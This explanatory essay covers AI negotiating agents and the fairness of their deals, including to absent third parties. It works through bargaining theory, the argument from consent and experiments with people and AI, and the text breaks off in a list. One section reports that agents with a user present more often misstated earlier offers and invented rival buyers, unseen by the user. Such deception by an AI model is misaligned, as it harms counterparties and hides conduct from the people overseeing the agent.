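# How AI negotiating agents treat people they do not represent, and how fair their deals are

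## Delegated bargaining and the people it affects

In delegated bargaining, an AI system negotiates on behalf of a person or organisation, called the user. The user tells the system, called the negotiating agent, what to aim for. The agent then exchanges offers with another party, the counterparty, and accepts or refuses a deal, with or without checking with the user first. Most of these agents run on large language models, AI that reads and writes ordinary text, so they can negotiate by email, in a chat window or over the phone. Some deals also affect people who take no part in them, such as the neighbours of a shop that arranges night deliveries.

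Some of these words have different meanings in agency law, the body of rules about acting for others. There, the user is the "principal", and "third party" means the person the agent deals with. Riedl and Desai (2025) use "third party" in that sense in *AI Agents and the Law* when they argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties. Nobody represents the shop's neighbours, and they cannot refuse the deal, so the term "absent third party" distinguishes them from the counterparty.

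### Products that already negotiate

By late 2026 both households and large companies were using such agents. Pine's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026) describes how its agent negotiates a household bill. The agent looks up the provider's prices and promotions, phones the provider, waits on hold, reaches the department that can grant a discount and argues for one. If the provider wants to verify the customer's identity, the agent sets up a short three-way call. Pine advertises savings such as $49 a month on an internet bill and says its agent makes no decision without the customer's approval.

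Pactum, which sells negotiating agents to corporate purchasing departments, says that more than 50 large companies, including Walmart and Honeywell, run $55 billion of spending through its software. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* reports that the agents have conducted over 2,500 negotiations for Honeywell, one of which saved the company $65,000 "with zero buyer involvement". These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover only the buyer's savings. Pactum also advertises that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, but this doesn't show what price they got.

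Meta launched Muse, a general-purpose personal agent, in September 2026. Meta's examples of what it might do include lowering a bill and selling a car, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but it handles some "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Paying subscribers can also have it phone businesses, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half, by Meta's count, which appears in NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Shopping is the most common use, so probably far fewer people use it to bargain. A retired technology worker in Houston had Muse cancel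 one subscription and negotiate a lower price on another, saving about $500 a year.

Some AI products phone businesses for users but make no offers, so they are not delegated bargaining in the strict sense. Google (2025) describes a feature that phones local shops in the United States to ask about stock and discounts, then sends the user a summary. Google also has a related feature that collects quotes from garages, hair salons and similar businesses and leaves any booking to the user.

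### One negotiation from briefing to approval

Delegated bargaining starts when a person briefs their agent. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), a private seller asks $15,000 for a used car. Her minimum is $12,000, and she tells her agent to walk away below $11,500. She also forbids it to reveal her minimum or that she is keen to sell.

That briefing leaves some things open, such as whether the agent may accept $12,100 without asking the seller. In *Faithful Delegates?*, a test of agents in consumer disputes and private sales, Liu (2026) settles this with two thresholds. The agent may accept an offer at or above the upper threshold without asking, must ask about an offer between the two, and may never accept one below the lower threshold. If the car's seller set the thresholds at $13,000 and $12,000, the agent would have to ask her about an offer of $12,100.

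Then come the offers. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, built a simulated version of the whole sequence, and their rules are a fair model of how it goes:

1. Each agent consults its user, if the user is present, about what the user wants.
2. One agent, which the software picks at random, opens with a proposal and a message to the other side.
3. The agents take turns. On each turn an agent can make a new proposal (a counteroffer), put a question to its user over a private channel, or accept the proposal on the table.
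4. When an agent accepts, its user, if present, has to consent. If the user says no, the talks continue.
5. If the turns run out without a deal, both users get a payout of zero.

Liu's agents can also reject an offer outright, hand over a document such as a receipt, appeal to someone more senior on the other side, or end the talks.

An agent can earn more when its user is involved. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight language models as agents, one of which also played the user. They compared talks in which one side had a user available with talks in which neither did. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Most of that gain came from what the user told the agent. A user who only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing to the payout, while a proper conversation before the first offer was enough to raise it by 7.0%.

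Having a user present was worse for the counterparty. Agents misbehaved towards it roughly twice as often, and the increase persisted when the user sent only stock replies. Misbehaviour included misstating an earlier offer and threatening to turn to rival buyers who did not exist. A language model judged the behaviour, and the two conditions differed in more than the user's presence, since an agent without a user had the user's preferences in its instructions while an agent with one had to ask for them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the user's approval as a safeguard for anybody else. The user sees only the private channel, not what the agent tells the other side.

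### Fallback, surplus and the range of possible prices

Whether a party should accept an offer depends on its fallback payoff, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation scholars call the course of action that yields this payoff the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, treats it as the minimum test of any proposal, since a deal can suit both sides only if each prefers it to its own alternative.

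In the used car example, suppose a dealer will pay the seller $12,000 and the buyer can get an equivalent car elsewhere for $14,000. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is its gain over its fallback, so at a price p the seller's surplus is p − 12,000 and the buyer's is 14,000 − p. The joint surplus is the sum of these, which is $2,000 at every price in the range. At $13,500 the seller gets $1,500 of it and the buyer gets $500. At $11,500 the seller is $500 worse off than if she had sold to the dealer, so the deal is not a mutual gain even if her agent agreed to it. If the dealer raised his offer to $14,500, no price would suit both sides, and a good agent would not make a deal.

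A single careless sentence can lose a user the entire gain from a deal. Liu scores an agent's result from 0, for a deal exactly at the user's limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. A simple rule-following agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added a sentence to its script that told the other side the user's limit, the average fell to 0.00. In the car example, the buyer's agent would hear the seller's limit of $12,000 and offer exactly that, so the buyer would take the entire $2,000. The counterparty in this test was a fixed program that always exploited a revealed limit. Liu notes that language models in that role often fail to do so, so the loss today is likely to be smaller.

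Sebenius corrects common usage of the term BATNA in two ways that matter here. First, even a weak party has a BATNA, though people sometimes say otherwise, because refusal always has some outcome, even if that is dismissal with no other job in sight. A person can therefore have full power to refuse, meaning the ability to block a deal so that the fallback applies, and get very little from it. Second, the fallback may depend on the other side. A sole supplier and its only customer will still be dealing with each other after a "no", and what each can expect then depends on both of them.

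### The people an agent does not represent

Suppose someone wants to sublet a flat for the summer, a student is looking for one, and both use negotiating agents that run on the same model. The student can refuse an offer, and the student's agent is as able as the other side's to notice a bad one. The split may still be uneven, because the two sides may have different alternatives if the talks fail. A student who has to move out on Saturday will probably pay more than one with a month to spare, however good the agent.

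A gardener who answers his own phone between jobs is in a weaker position when a homeowner's agent calls with six rival quotes, as is a small supplier whose cheap agent faces a retailer's expensive one. Both can refuse a bad deal, but they may not be able to recognize one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had agents on nine models bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 simulated negotiations. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and 0.0% for the strongest. The agents had the profit formulas in their instructions and could have rejected those contracts. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the automatic profit checks that a company would normally put around such an agent, so the 19.2% rate applies to models without that safeguard.

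Bargaining strength depends only partly on the quality of the agent, though. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist writes that Muse found a cheaper plan from his internet provider and asked whether it should call the company's retention team. The clerk who answers may have no AI to help, but the provider sets its own prices and decides what the clerk may concede. Losing a customer also matters less to the provider than it would to a gardener.

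A third party who is absent from a negotiation has no agent and no power to refuse the deal. Suppose a supermarket's agent and a haulage firm's agent agree that lorries will unload at three in the morning, when the roads are empty. This saves the haulier $300 a week and the supermarket $200, but the noise wakes the neighbours, who would together pay $800 a week to stop it. The neighbours' loss is an externality, a gain or loss that a deal causes for someone who is not party to it. The joint surplus is $500 a week for the two firms, but minus $300 when the neighbours are included. Both agents have served their users well, and the two firms, who are the only ones able to refuse the deal, have no reason to do so.

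Externalities can also be gains, as when the same deal takes lorries off the road during the school run. Whether the people affected are absent from the bargaining depends on the procedure. If the supermarket needed the consent of a residents' association to change its delivery hours, the neighbours would have a representative and a veto, and the supermarket's agent would have to bargain with them too.

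We can learn little from the experiments above about people in the neighbours' position. Pan and colleagues, Liu, and Liang and Xu all score outcomes for the parties in the talks. Li and Shi come closest, because some of their cases test whether an agent protects the confidences of people outside the conversation, for instance by withholding the names of other witnesses to an incident. But the harm in those cases comes from disclosure, not from the terms of a deal.

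### Two games that isolate the power to refuse

Real negotiations differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the power to refuse. Economists use two very simple games to do so.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, say $100, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has to accept it. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a division of $100, which the second player can accept or refuse. Both get the proposed amounts if the second player accepts, and nothing if the second player refuses.

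The sum and the first player's task are the same in both games, and only the second player's power changes. Suppose that a proposer gives $20 as dictator and offers $45 in the ultimatum game (invented figures). The $20 might reflect generosity, habit or a sense of fairness, but not fear of refusal, since the other player cannot refuse it. The further $25 appears only when the other player can block the deal, so it is a reasonable measure of what the power to refuse is worth to that player. This protection depends on the proposer believing that the other player would turn down a small share, even at a loss. A second player who cared only about money would accept a single dollar rather than get nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more than that.

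In a less common variant, the impunity game, the second player can reject a share, but the first player keeps hers regardless. Rejection is therefore only a protest, like a neighbour's complaint about lorries to a supermarket that is free to ignore him.

The counterparty in a negotiation resembles the second player in the ultimatum game, but can also make counteroffers. The absent third party is closer to the recipient in the dictator game. However, the neighbours can end up worse off than they started, unlike a recipient in the standard version of that game. The supermarket and the haulier also have to satisfy each other, and may do so at the neighbours' expense, whereas the dictator decides alone. An AI model's generosity in a dictator game is therefore indirect evidence of how its deals would treat outsiders.

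Despite its name, the "Ultimatum" task in Pan and colleagues' experiments is a negotiation over $100 in which the two sides exchange proposals over several turns. Unlike a dictator game, it gives the second player both a veto and the chance to make counteroffers, so any difference in results between the two games could come from either.

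## What makes a deal fair, and to whom

Suppose a shop (the buyer) and its supplier (the seller) can choose between two delivery contracts. Under deal A, the lorry comes by day. The buyer and the seller each gain $50 a week, and a neighbour is unaffected. Under deal B, the lorry comes at night, which saves both firms money but wakes the neighbour. The buyer and the seller each gain $60 a week, and the neighbour loses $50. Everyone's fallback payoff is zero, so these amounts are also the surpluses.

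| | Buyer | Seller | Neighbour | Total for the two firms | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Deal B | 60 | 60 | −50 | 120 | 70 |

Two competent agents that cared only about their users would settle on B. Whether B is fair depends on which standard of fairness we use, and even more on whether we count the neighbour's interests.

### Dividing a gain between two parties

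The simplest standard is an equal split of the surplus. Both deals split it equally between the two firms. For the used car, where the seller's fallback was $12,000 and the buyer's was $14,000, an equal split means a price of $13,000.

Equal splits give odd results when one side has far more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Most people would say that the seller took advantage of her. But if she values her life at $1 million, she received 99.9% of the surplus. An equal split would have put the price at about $500,000, which hardly seems fairer to her.

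*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) sketches a negotiation assistant that would let its user choose between equality and two other principles, equity and need. Equity gives each side a share proportional to what it invested. If the supplier had paid three quarters of the cost of setting up deal B, it would get $90 of the $120. Need gives the larger share to whoever needs it more, so a struggling corner shop would get more than a supermarket chain.

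An agent can't work out how great a party's need is from the worst terms that party would accept. A person in great need may accept almost anything, while a rich one can hold out for more, so Jonker and colleagues reject any definition of need based on these limits. An agent that set the price halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits would give a poor seller a lower price because she was poor. Another question is how much need a single deal should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether someone who buys an apple from a stall must pay enough to cover the stallholder's basic needs for a day, and how the answer changes if she sells many apples.

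If we care only about joint surplus, how the two firms divide it doesn't matter. B is better than A because it produces $120 rather than $100, and it would still be $20 better if the buyer took the whole $120.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers of equal skill would agree on if each knew the other's preferences. He showed that the answer is the deal with the largest product of the two surpluses, provided that the solution meets four conditions:

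- No other available deal would be better for both.
- The choice of units for one party's gains makes no difference.
- If the two parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If some deals that they would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains, which favours balanced splits. Dividing $100 equally gives a product of 2,500, compared with 900 for a split of $90 and $10. When the parties can pay each other and each values every dollar equally, the Nash solution maximises their joint surplus and divides it equally.

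Without money, the two standards can favor different deals. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the total would rise from 17 to 18 if Bill kept it (assuming we can add their points together, which Nash does not). But the gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. The Nash solution therefore gives Jack the ball, which leaves him one point better off and the total one point lower.

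Of our two deals, B has the higher Nash product for the bargainers, 3,600 against 2,500. Both deals treat the firms equally, so B scores higher because it gives each firm more, not because it is fairer between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people who wasted part of their gain and kept $40 each instead of $50 would be foolish, but neither would have treated the other unfairly.

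Nash's rule is also not the only one with a proof. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. Kalai later proposed the egalitarian solution, which Jonker and colleagues describe as the deal that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. We still have to decide which axioms describe fairness, because the proofs only establish which rule follows from which axioms.

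### Counting the neighbour

Adding the neighbour reverses most of these verdicts.

| Standard | Buyer and seller only | Buyer, seller and neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | A and B tie | Neither is equal, but A is closer |
| Largest joint surplus | B (120 against 100) | A (100 against 70) |
| Nash product | B (3,600 against 2,500) | No answer |
| Best result for the worst-off party | B (60 against 50) | A (0 against −50) |

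Equity and need are missing from the table because they depend on what each person invested and how much each needs, which the payoffs don't show. The neighbour invested nothing, so she has no claim to a share of the profit under equity, but that doesn't mean she should pay $50 towards it.

The Nash product can't be used to compare the deals for three people because Nash's method applies only where everyone involved could gain, and the neighbour gains from neither deal. Multiplying anyway gives zero for A and a negative number for B, but A scores higher only because B's product has a single negative factor. If two neighbours each lost $50 under B, the negatives would cancel and B would get a large positive score.

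Nash also assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This assumption is reasonable for a buyer and a seller but false for a neighbour, whom the firms can wake without their consent. An agent that maximises the bargainers' Nash product can therefore be fair to the counterparty and still pick a deal that harms someone else.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

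So far we have judged the deals from outside. What a bargainer will do depends on her own preferences, and these may include a dislike of inequality. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for this:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

- Uᵢ is the value that person i places on the outcome, and xᵢ is the money she gets.
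- The first sum adds up how far each other person j is ahead of her. Its weight, αᵢ, is the envy weight.
- The second sum adds up how far she is ahead of each other person. Its weight, βᵢ, is the guilt weight.
- n is the number of people in the group she compares herself with, herself included. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages, so that inequality doesn't matter more just because the group is large.

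Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (βᵢ ≤ αᵢ), and that the guilt weight, βᵢ, is at least 0 and less than 1. In a group of two, a person who is ahead and has a guilt weight of 0.5 doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person. With a weight of 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

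Suppose a buyer has a guilt weight of 0.4 and counts the neighbour, so n = 3. She does as well as the seller in both deals, and nobody does better than her.

- Deal A: 50 − (0.4 / 2) × 50 = 40
- Deal B: 60 − (0.4 / 2) × 110 = 38

She prefers A if she counts the neighbour. If she doesn't, there is no inequality for her to dislike, so A is worth 50 to her and B is worth 60, and she prefers B. Her guilt weight is the same in both cases.

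The formula doesn't specify who belongs in the group. Fehr and Schmidt include every player in laboratory experiments, but they say that in general the choice is an empirical question. They cite evidence that workers in non-unionised firms compare themselves only with their own firm and the people in it. A shopkeeper might well consider the woman next door, but an agent has less reason to consider her if its instructions mention only a buyer and a seller.

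Counting the neighbour may not be enough either. In this example, a buyer prefers A only if her guilt weight is above one third. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have a guilt weight of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6, figures they chose to fit the results of ultimatum games. If those figures are about right, 60% of buyers would choose B even if they all counted the neighbour. The other 40% would still sign B if the only alternative were no deal, because B is worth 27 to them and no deal is worth 0. Any buyer with a guilt weight below 1 would do the same.

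The formula also measures inequality, not harm. It subtracts 10 points for guilt from our buyer's value of deal A, although A doesn't affect the neighbour. If B's $50 loss is instead split among five neighbours, who lose $10 each, a buyer who takes all five into account values A at about 33 and B at about 37. She therefore switches to B, although the total harm is the same as before.

The formula also fits badly with the dictator game, whose recipient, like the neighbour, has no power to refuse. It predicts that a dictator gives away either half the money or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the formula could account for this if guilt didn't rise in proportion to how much more the dictator has than the recipient.

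Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the same formula to language models such as GPT-4, now long out of date, by having them play both roles in the ultimatum game. The models that understood the game well enough to be scored generally had higher guilt weights and lower envy weights than people, so they tended to offer more and accept worse offers. But the game involves no one except its two players, so the guilt weights don't show whether a model would consider a neighbour affected by a deal.

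### Paying the neighbour

Suppose thicker windows cut the neighbour's loss from deal B to $10. B now earns each firm $60 and costs the neighbour $10, for a net gain of $110, compared with $100 under A. If each firm also gives her $5, each keeps $55, which is more than it would get under A, and she is no worse off than with no deal.

The firms could not have done this when her loss was $50. Paying her $25 each would have left each with $35, less than the $50 they would have got from A. If the firms had to compensate her, they would therefore choose night deliveries only when their gain was larger than her loss.

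The firms may be able to afford compensation and still not pay it. By the standard of largest joint surplus, payoffs of 60, 60 and −10 are just as good as 55, 55 and 0, since both add up to $110. Guilt doesn't help much either. Our buyer with a guilt weight of 0.4 counts the neighbour but still values the deal at 46 without compensation and 44 with it. A buyer with a weight of 0.6 would also rather keep her $5, though only just (39 against 38.5). Somebody else, such as a court, a regulator or the designer of their agents, would probably have to make the firms pay.

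Compensation of $10 also gives the neighbour none of the gain. If the firms needed her permission for night deliveries, she could ask for more. But they could still choose A without it, so the three would be bargaining over only the $10 by which B's total exceeds A's. Splitting that equally would leave each firm with $53.33 a week and the neighbour $3.33 a week better off than with compensation alone. Her gain from a veto is small because the firms have a good alternative.

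### Fair procedure

We can also judge a deal by how the parties reached it. Jonker and colleagues list four kinds of fairness in negotiation, taken from the political scientist Cecilia Albin: structural, process, procedural and outcome fairness. Only outcome fairness concerns the result. The other three cover matters such as who takes part, how the parties treat each other and what method they use to reach agreement.

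Some philosophers have judged prices by what goods would sell for in a fair market, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John Locke thought that a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that was the going rate there. But if anchors normally sold for £100, he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. More recently, Alan Wertheimer defined the fair price as the one that goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. This definition handles the case of the desert hiker much better than an equal split does, since water is cheap where many people sell it. But it doesn't help the neighbour, because night deliveries would keep her awake even if a perfectly competitive market gave the shop and the supplier a fair price.

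### The argument from consent

Many people would apply a simpler procedural test, under which a deal is fair because everyone in it agreed. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Each party could have refused and taken its fallback payoff.
2. Each party understood the terms well enough to compare them with that fallback.
3. Each party accepted, so each expected to gain.
4. A deal that every party accepts freely, with understanding and in the expectation of gain is fair to those parties.
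5. The deal makes nobody else worse off.

It follows that the deal is fair. People who use the argument often leave out the fifth premise, perhaps because it is obviously true in the cases they have in mind.

Premise 4 is harder to accept when one party is desperate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman on holiday has to sell her phone because a thief has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get as much as $1,000 for it, but she needs the money now, and the only buyer she can find will pay at most $200. She would accept as little as $100, so an equal split and the Nash solution both give a price of $150. She can refuse, she understands the terms, and she gains from the deal. But her fallback is poor only because somebody robbed her, and the buyer profits from that.

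The buyer's defender will say that the buyer didn't rob her, and that she would be worse off if he had walked away. This reply assumes that exploiting people cannot be seriously wrong if it is better for them than neglecting them. Barnes, in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, calls this the non-worseness claim and discusses its use in defence of sweatshops. The defender can add that pressure alone doesn't make a price unfair, since a woman who forgot her lunch will pay extra for a sandwich and has no grounds for complaint.

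I think the reply is a good reason not to prohibit the sale. It doesn't show that $150 is a fair price, because a person can do better than she would with no deal and still do worse than she would with a fair one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also separates whether a deal is unfair from whether the state should ban it. The lunch example works because the woman, unlike the phone seller, caused her own problem. Ferguson, a philosopher who writes on exploitation, rejects the common view that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong. If he is right, we would need a reason other than the unfair price to blame the buyer.

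Premise 2 fails when a party is misinformed, so that party's acceptance is poor evidence that it gains from the deal. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations often accepted contracts that lost money for one side, although their instructions included the profit formulas. A user who had set a limit in advance and let the agent sign would have "agreed" to such a contract without seeing it.

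A defender can reply that information takes effort to acquire, so those who have it may profit from it, and those who lack it should do their own research or hire a better agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly agrees. It says that unequal information is not always unfair, since professors earn a living from knowing more than their students, but that deception is unfair. So the reply may justify a buyer who has studied the market more closely, but not the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment that misstated earlier offers.

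The case of the supplier whose agent misreads a formula is harder, because nobody deceived the supplier. The argument from consent doesn't apply, since it requires both sides to expect to benefit from terms they understood, and the supplier's side didn't understand them. Perhaps the supplier should still bear the loss because it chose the agent, but that is an argument about responsibility rather than consent.

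Premise 5 fails because a third party is absent from the negotiation. Deal B easily satisfies the first four premises but costs that third party, the neighbour, $50. A defender has at least three replies.

The first is to conclude only that B is fair to the buyer and the seller, and to leave the neighbour's sleep to the noise laws. This is consistent, but it protects her only as well as those laws do, and it gives up the claim that the deal is fair without qualification.

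Another reply is that the firms can compensate her, which makes premise 5 true again. This works if they actually pay and the amount is right. The firms have a reason to put her loss at $10 even if she would put it at $30, and she isn't there to correct them. With a veto, she could refuse until the offer was high enough.

The most ambitious reply is that the woman next door to the loading bay would have consented to the general rule. Everybody is sometimes a customer and sometimes a neighbour, so people might agree in advance to let firms make whatever contracts they like. Someone with an equal chance of being the buyer, the seller or the neighbour can expect $33.33 from A and $23.33 from B, so they would reject a rule that lets the firms choose B. If the neighbour's loss were only $10, they could expect $36.67 from B and would accept the rule, even without compensation. But this argument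 assumes that people take turns in these roles, and the woman next door is always the neighbour.

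## What happens to absent third parties

Two bargainers who cared only about money would sign deal B, although its night deliveries cost the neighbour $50 a week. But people often care about other things too, so a fair test of AI agents needs to measure, as a baseline, how much people give up to protect someone who has no say in the deal.

### A player who cannot refuse

In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth and van Damme (1993) added a third person to the ultimatum game. They had 216 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands play in groups of three. The proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among all three players and had to give each of them at least 5. The responder could accept or refuse, and a refusal left all three with nothing. The third player had no decision to make.

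In the later rounds, when the responder could see the whole proposal, proposers gave her about 40 points, gave the passive player about 10, and kept roughly 70 for themselves. The two recipients had done equally little to earn the money, and the main difference between them was that the responder could block the deal.

Güth and van Damme also varied what the responder saw before she decided. In some rounds she saw only her own share, so she couldn't object to how the proposer had treated the passive player. She still got about a third of the points, but the passive player's share fell almost to the minimum of 5. In other rounds she saw only the passive player's share, and her veto did very little for her. Proposers gave her even less than they gave the passive player, and kept more for themselves than in either of the other conditions.

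Güth and van Damme conclude that proposers had no intrinsic interest in a fair result. Proposers gave a decent share to a person who could both see it and refuse it, and very little to anyone else. The passive player got a few more points when the responder could see everything, which suggests that proposers expected the responder to stand up for her.

Once responders had some experience, none of them refused a proposal purely for the passive player's sake. Half of the students went through all three information conditions in turn. Responders in this group refused 1 of 108 proposals when they could see everything, 3 of 108 when they saw only their own share, and 18 of 108 when they saw only the passive player's. They don't seem to have been protecting her in those 18 cases, because they turned down high shares for her as well as low ones. Güth and van Damme think they used her share as a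 clue to their own, taking a low share as a sign of a greedy proposer and a high one as a sign of a proposer who was only pretending to be generous.

But a refusal would have taken the 10 points away from her and given her nothing in return, so even a responder who cared about her had a good reason to accept. The neighbour, however, benefits from a refusal, because she can sleep if the shop turns down night deliveries. The Tilburg experiment is therefore good evidence of how little people offer someone without a veto, but weak evidence of whether they would refuse a deal that harms an outsider.

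### When a refusal would help the outsider

Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, changed the game so that a refusal could benefit the third player. Each proposer (most were students in Pittsburgh) split $15 with two other players. The experimenters randomly picked one of those two as the responder, who could accept or refuse the split. If the responder refused, she and the proposer got nothing, but the third player received a payment of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session.

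The median offer was $7 for the proposer and $4 for each of the others. When a refusal paid the third player $12, refusing this offer would cost the responder $4 and leave the third player $8 better off. Kagel and Wolfe also ran a session in which a refusal cost the third player $10 of the $15 that everyone had received at the start.

| Effect of a refusal on the third player | Share of offers that responders refused |
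|---|---|
| Gets nothing | 21% |
| Gets $1 | 15% |
| Gets $3 | 18% |
| Gets $12 | 22% |
| Loses $10 | 14% |

The responder's own share mattered far more. In the sessions without the $10 loss, responders refused 80% of offers below $2.50 and only 12% of higher ones.

These overall rates hide some differences, because proposers did not make the same offers in every session. Responders refused 23% of offers of about $4 when the third player would get nothing, but 10% when she would get $12. Each percentage is based on only 6 refusals, and when Kagel and Wolfe controlled for the size of the offer, the $12 payment had no statistically significant effect.

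The $12 payment should have made responders refuse more often if they cared a lot about the third player, and less often if they disliked being behind her. These motives could have cancelled out, so the session with the $10 loss is a cleaner test. There, a responder who cared about the third player and one who disliked inequality would both have had a new reason to accept. The refusal rate fell, but not significantly once Kagel and Wolfe took the offers into account. Only 14 people made the decisions in that session, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

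The results fit poorly with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which Kagel and Wolfe set out to test. Suppose the proposer keeps $9 and offers $3 to each of the other two players, and a refusal would pay the third player $12. With an envy weight of α, accepting is worth 3 − (α / 2) × 6, or 3 − 3α, to the responder. Refusing is worth 0 − (α / 2) × 12, or −6α. Under the formula, accepting is better however envious she is, but responders in the $12 session refused 28% of offers of about $3.

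The formula can still fit this result if responders compared themselves only with the proposer. Kagel and Wolfe object that a formula predicts very little if we can choose a new comparison group for every experiment. They think responders may instead have wanted to punish a stingy proposer, whatever happened to anyone else. Either explanation is bad for outsiders, because responders would be disregarding the third player, whose "near invisibility" Kagel and Wolfe note.

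Proposers in this experiment were much kinder to the third player than those in Tilburg. They gave the other two players equal amounts in 71% of offers, and the most common offer was an equal three-way split. This was probably because proposers didn't know which of the two would have the veto, so they couldn't secure a deal by favoring the responder over the other player. The shop and the supplier, by contrast, know who lives next to the loading bay. When roles are fixed in advance, passive players mostly receive small amounts, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*.

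### Gains that come from outsiders

The passive player in Tilburg could be treated stingily but could not end up with less than she started with. In business, a deal can leave an outsider worse off. Gillespie and Bazerman, who study negotiation, called this "parasitic integration". In negotiation, "integration" means finding terms that make a deal better for both sides, and it is parasitic when the improvement is taken from someone outside the deal. Bazerman later called it "parasitic value creation". According to Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking*, negotiators focus so narrowly on benefits for the people at the table that they overlook the harm to everyone else.

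The Program on Negotiation gives the example of collusion between bidders. Suppose two dealers want the same painting at an auction. One would pay up to $10,000 and the other up to $9,000, and the seller will accept anything from $5,000. If they compete, the price rises to about $9,000. If the second dealer agrees to stay away, the first buys the painting for $5,000, which saves about $4,000 for the two to share. Both are better off, and a negotiation instructor might well praise them for finding the deal. But the seller loses the same $4,000, so the deal creates no value overall.

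When bargainers choose one deal over another, subtracting the outsiders' loss from the bargainers' extra gain shows how much of that gain is parasitic. The dealers gain $4,000 and the seller loses $4,000, which leaves zero. The shop and the supplier together gain $20 a week by choosing B over A, and the neighbour loses $50, which leaves −$30. If thicker windows cut her loss to $10, the result is $10, so half of the firms' gain is new value and half comes from her.

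Bill and Jack's swap of a ball and a pen in Nash's example affects nobody else. But nothing in the negotiation itself distinguishes this kind of gain from one that harms a third party. An agent that searches for terms both users prefer will find night deliveries in the same way that it finds a more convenient payment date, unless its instructions or training make it consider the neighbour. An agent that is better at finding such terms could therefore do her more harm.

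Overlooking an outsider is also different from deciding that she doesn't matter. The proposers in Tilburg wrote down the passive player's share themselves, so they can't have overlooked her. A purchasing manager who agrees to a delivery at three in the morning may never think about the neighbors, and may change the time if someone mentions them.

Many people will spare an outsider harm when they can do so cheaply and directly. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), firms in a laboratory market could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. Many firms and buyers in Switzerland kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid more for it. The harmful product was more common in China, although Swiss and Chinese participants showed similar concern for others when tested outside the market. In both countries,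 buyers in the market showed less concern for others than people who faced a comparable choice on their own.

The market experiment is the closest of these human experiments to the neighbour's case, because its trades between two willing parties took money from someone who had no part in them. Its results are also more encouraging than Kagel and Wolfe's, perhaps partly because helping the third party cost less. A buyer could do so by paying a little more for a different product, while a responder had to give up her whole share. The shop is in the buyer's position as long as deal A is available, because leaving the neighbour in peace costs it only $10 a week.

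### Three traders and an AI delegate

Among experiments with AI agents, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to the situation of an outsider. In it, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours. The value of each colour differed from player to player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players earned money according to the value they had gained.

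Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
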